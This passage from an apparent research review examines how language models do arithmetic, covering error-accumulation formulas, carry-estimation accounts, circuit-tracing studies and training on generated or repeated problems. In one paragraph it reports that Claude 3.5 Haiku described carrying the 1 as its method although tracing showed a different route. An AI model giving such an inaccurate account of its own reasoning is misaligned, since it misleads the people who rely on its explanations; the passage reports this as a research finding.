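| Length of task | Accumulating errors (*r* = 0.0001) | Independent slips (ε = 0.46%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When errors accumulate, a model is almost perfect up to some length and then fails quickly, so a sudden drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the model never learned the rule. Critics drew that conclusion when language models failed at long versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Raju and Netrapalli put a simple algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, so the models did not have to find one. Accuracy still collapsed on long solutions, and the formula fitted the drop.

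They tested eight tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with 200,000 prompts. The formula described nearly all the results, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, and a model using a shortcut that works up to some length would also produce one. Their other experiments are more informative. In one, they reduced Flash's multiplication errors by having it label each digit with its place, which should make the right digit easier to attend to. Flash with the labels outperformed Pro without them. The extra working also changed the method, so better attention may not be the only reason for the improvement.

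The formula failed completely only for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy rose and fell erratically with length. When the prompt made Pro follow a fixed procedure, its results fitted the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, it could follow a rule for addition when told to, but did not consistently choose one by itself.

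A slip can also be hard to distinguish from a shortcut. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models estimate the carry into each column as a continuous quantity and round it down. To get this quantity, add a tenth of the sum of the next column to the right, a hundredth of the one after that, and so on. In 147 + 255, the carry into the hundreds is

9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02,

which rounds down to 1. In 147 + 252, it is 0.99, which rounds down to 0. A little noise can push either value across the boundary and make the first digit wrong by one. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, errors did cluster where the quantity was close to a whole number.

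Noise of a fixed size would affect long carries most. If the next *k* columns each sum to 9, a carry from beyond them can change the estimate by as little as 10^(−(*k*+1)). For a carry through seven columns, that is one part in a hundred million. If a model works this way, its errors on most sums would look random, but it would fail systematically on long carries, like the small adders with a limited view. Writing out the working avoids the problem because the model can then work out one carry at a time.

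This account does not extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products and found that the account fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. The model seems to determine the digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the models from Google and Meta did not show it.

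### What circuits show about arithmetic

Researchers can narrow down a model's method by studying its errors, or look for the method inside the model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced language models' answers to short arithmetic problems back to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit it. The right answer fits more of these patterns than any other, so it usually gets the highest score, even though no single neuron solves the problem. They call this a *bag of heuristics* and contrast it with an algorithm.

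*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, reports that some language models represent numbers on a helix, a coil that combines circles with a straight line. The position around a circle can give the last digit, for example, while the position along the line gives the overall size. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into one for the sum, much as small networks add angles in modular arithmetic. Bolton and colleagues note that interventions on the helix affect the model's answers, so the model uses it to add.

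Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gave a third account, based on tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which the tracing had not found. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of which method it used.

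These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and one that responds to a range of answers follows a wave with a much longer period. The same neuron could therefore count as a heuristic in one study and as part of a helix in another. Anthropic's two pathways also match the helix's division between overall size and last digit.

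Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form one general method. If the model combines numbers by trigonometry, it should add correctly wherever its helix is accurate enough. If it uses a bag of heuristics instead, it could fail wherever training left too few neurons to pick out the answer. Later work has not settled the question. Bolton and colleagues cite a study that found wave-like representations of numbers in several model families, where the cleanness of the waves predicted a model's accuracy. That supports the helix as a representation, but heuristics could also draw their patterns from the same waves. Another study they cite found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that treat a three-digit number as a single token, which fits neither account neatly.

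Short sums may also be a poor test of whether a model has learned a rule. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, and a large model can easily store them all. How it answers 36 + 59 in one go is little evidence of how it adds two 300-digit numbers by writing out the steps, each of which needs only two digits and a carry.

Mohsenvand's own system shows how a small table can support an exact rule. A program displays one column of a problem at a time to a language model with 0.8 billion weights. The model gives the digit, the carry and the next operation, and the program writes them down and moves on. There are only 242 possible displays for addition and 2,446 across all the system's operations. After training, the model got every one right. Mohsenvand proved that it must therefore be right on problems of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. The system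 solved all 220 problems in the comparison.

The model by itself has learned a table, and it carries out the rule only in combination with the program. Without the extra training, the model got only 12 of the 2,446 displays right. The guarantee covers calculation but not the choice of what to calculate, and a version trained for conversation set up about 7% of new word problems incorrectly.

Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee if a model reads its own earlier steps, as language models normally do. The proof uses models in which a small disturbance grows as the text gets longer. Each model passes every test up to some length and fails beyond it. Real models need not behave this way, but a perfect score on fresh problems cannot rule it out.

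### Training on generated problems

Generators can supply training problems as well as tests. They suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check each answer and nobody has to write out a solution. Reasoning Gym, a public collection from 2025, has more than 100 generators for tasks such as algebra, logic and games. Most can produce unlimited problems and adjust their difficulty.

*RLVE* (2025) used 400 generators that produce harder problems as the model improves. The paper trained a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The model's average score on six separate reasoning tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continued training on its original problems raised the average by only 0.49 points, with more than three times as much computation. Training on generated problems therefore improved performance on other tasks, but only modestly.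 The gain also came from many varied generators, so it does not show that endless fresh problems from a single generator would help as much.

Large language models can also learn more from repeated problems than from fresh ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Kopiczko and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on worked solutions. On difficult mathematics and science tests, 128 passes through 400 examples gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher than one pass through 51,200 examples, although both runs processed the same number in total. Liu and colleagues list this result alongside the cases in which small networks learn faster from small datasets. Their explanation for those cases may not apply to this model, because it depends on how the layers of an untrained network grow, and this model had already learned from a vast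 amount of text.

Wang and colleagues reported the most extreme case in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, repeatedly on a single problem, and its accuracy on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Most of the gain came from formatting answers correctly, but 8.6 percentage points remained after they allowed for this.

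One problem cannot contain the methods needed for hundreds of others, so the model must have acquired those methods earlier, and the training made it use them more often. Repetition therefore plays a different role here than in multiplication modulo 67, where small networks started with no knowledge of the task. The same explanation could account for some of the gains from generators, since a model that improves on algebra after practising logic puzzles may only have become more careful. To show that generated problems had taught a new rule, researchers would need to choose a task that the model could not solve before training, even in many attempts, and then test the trained model on kinds of input that the generator had left out.
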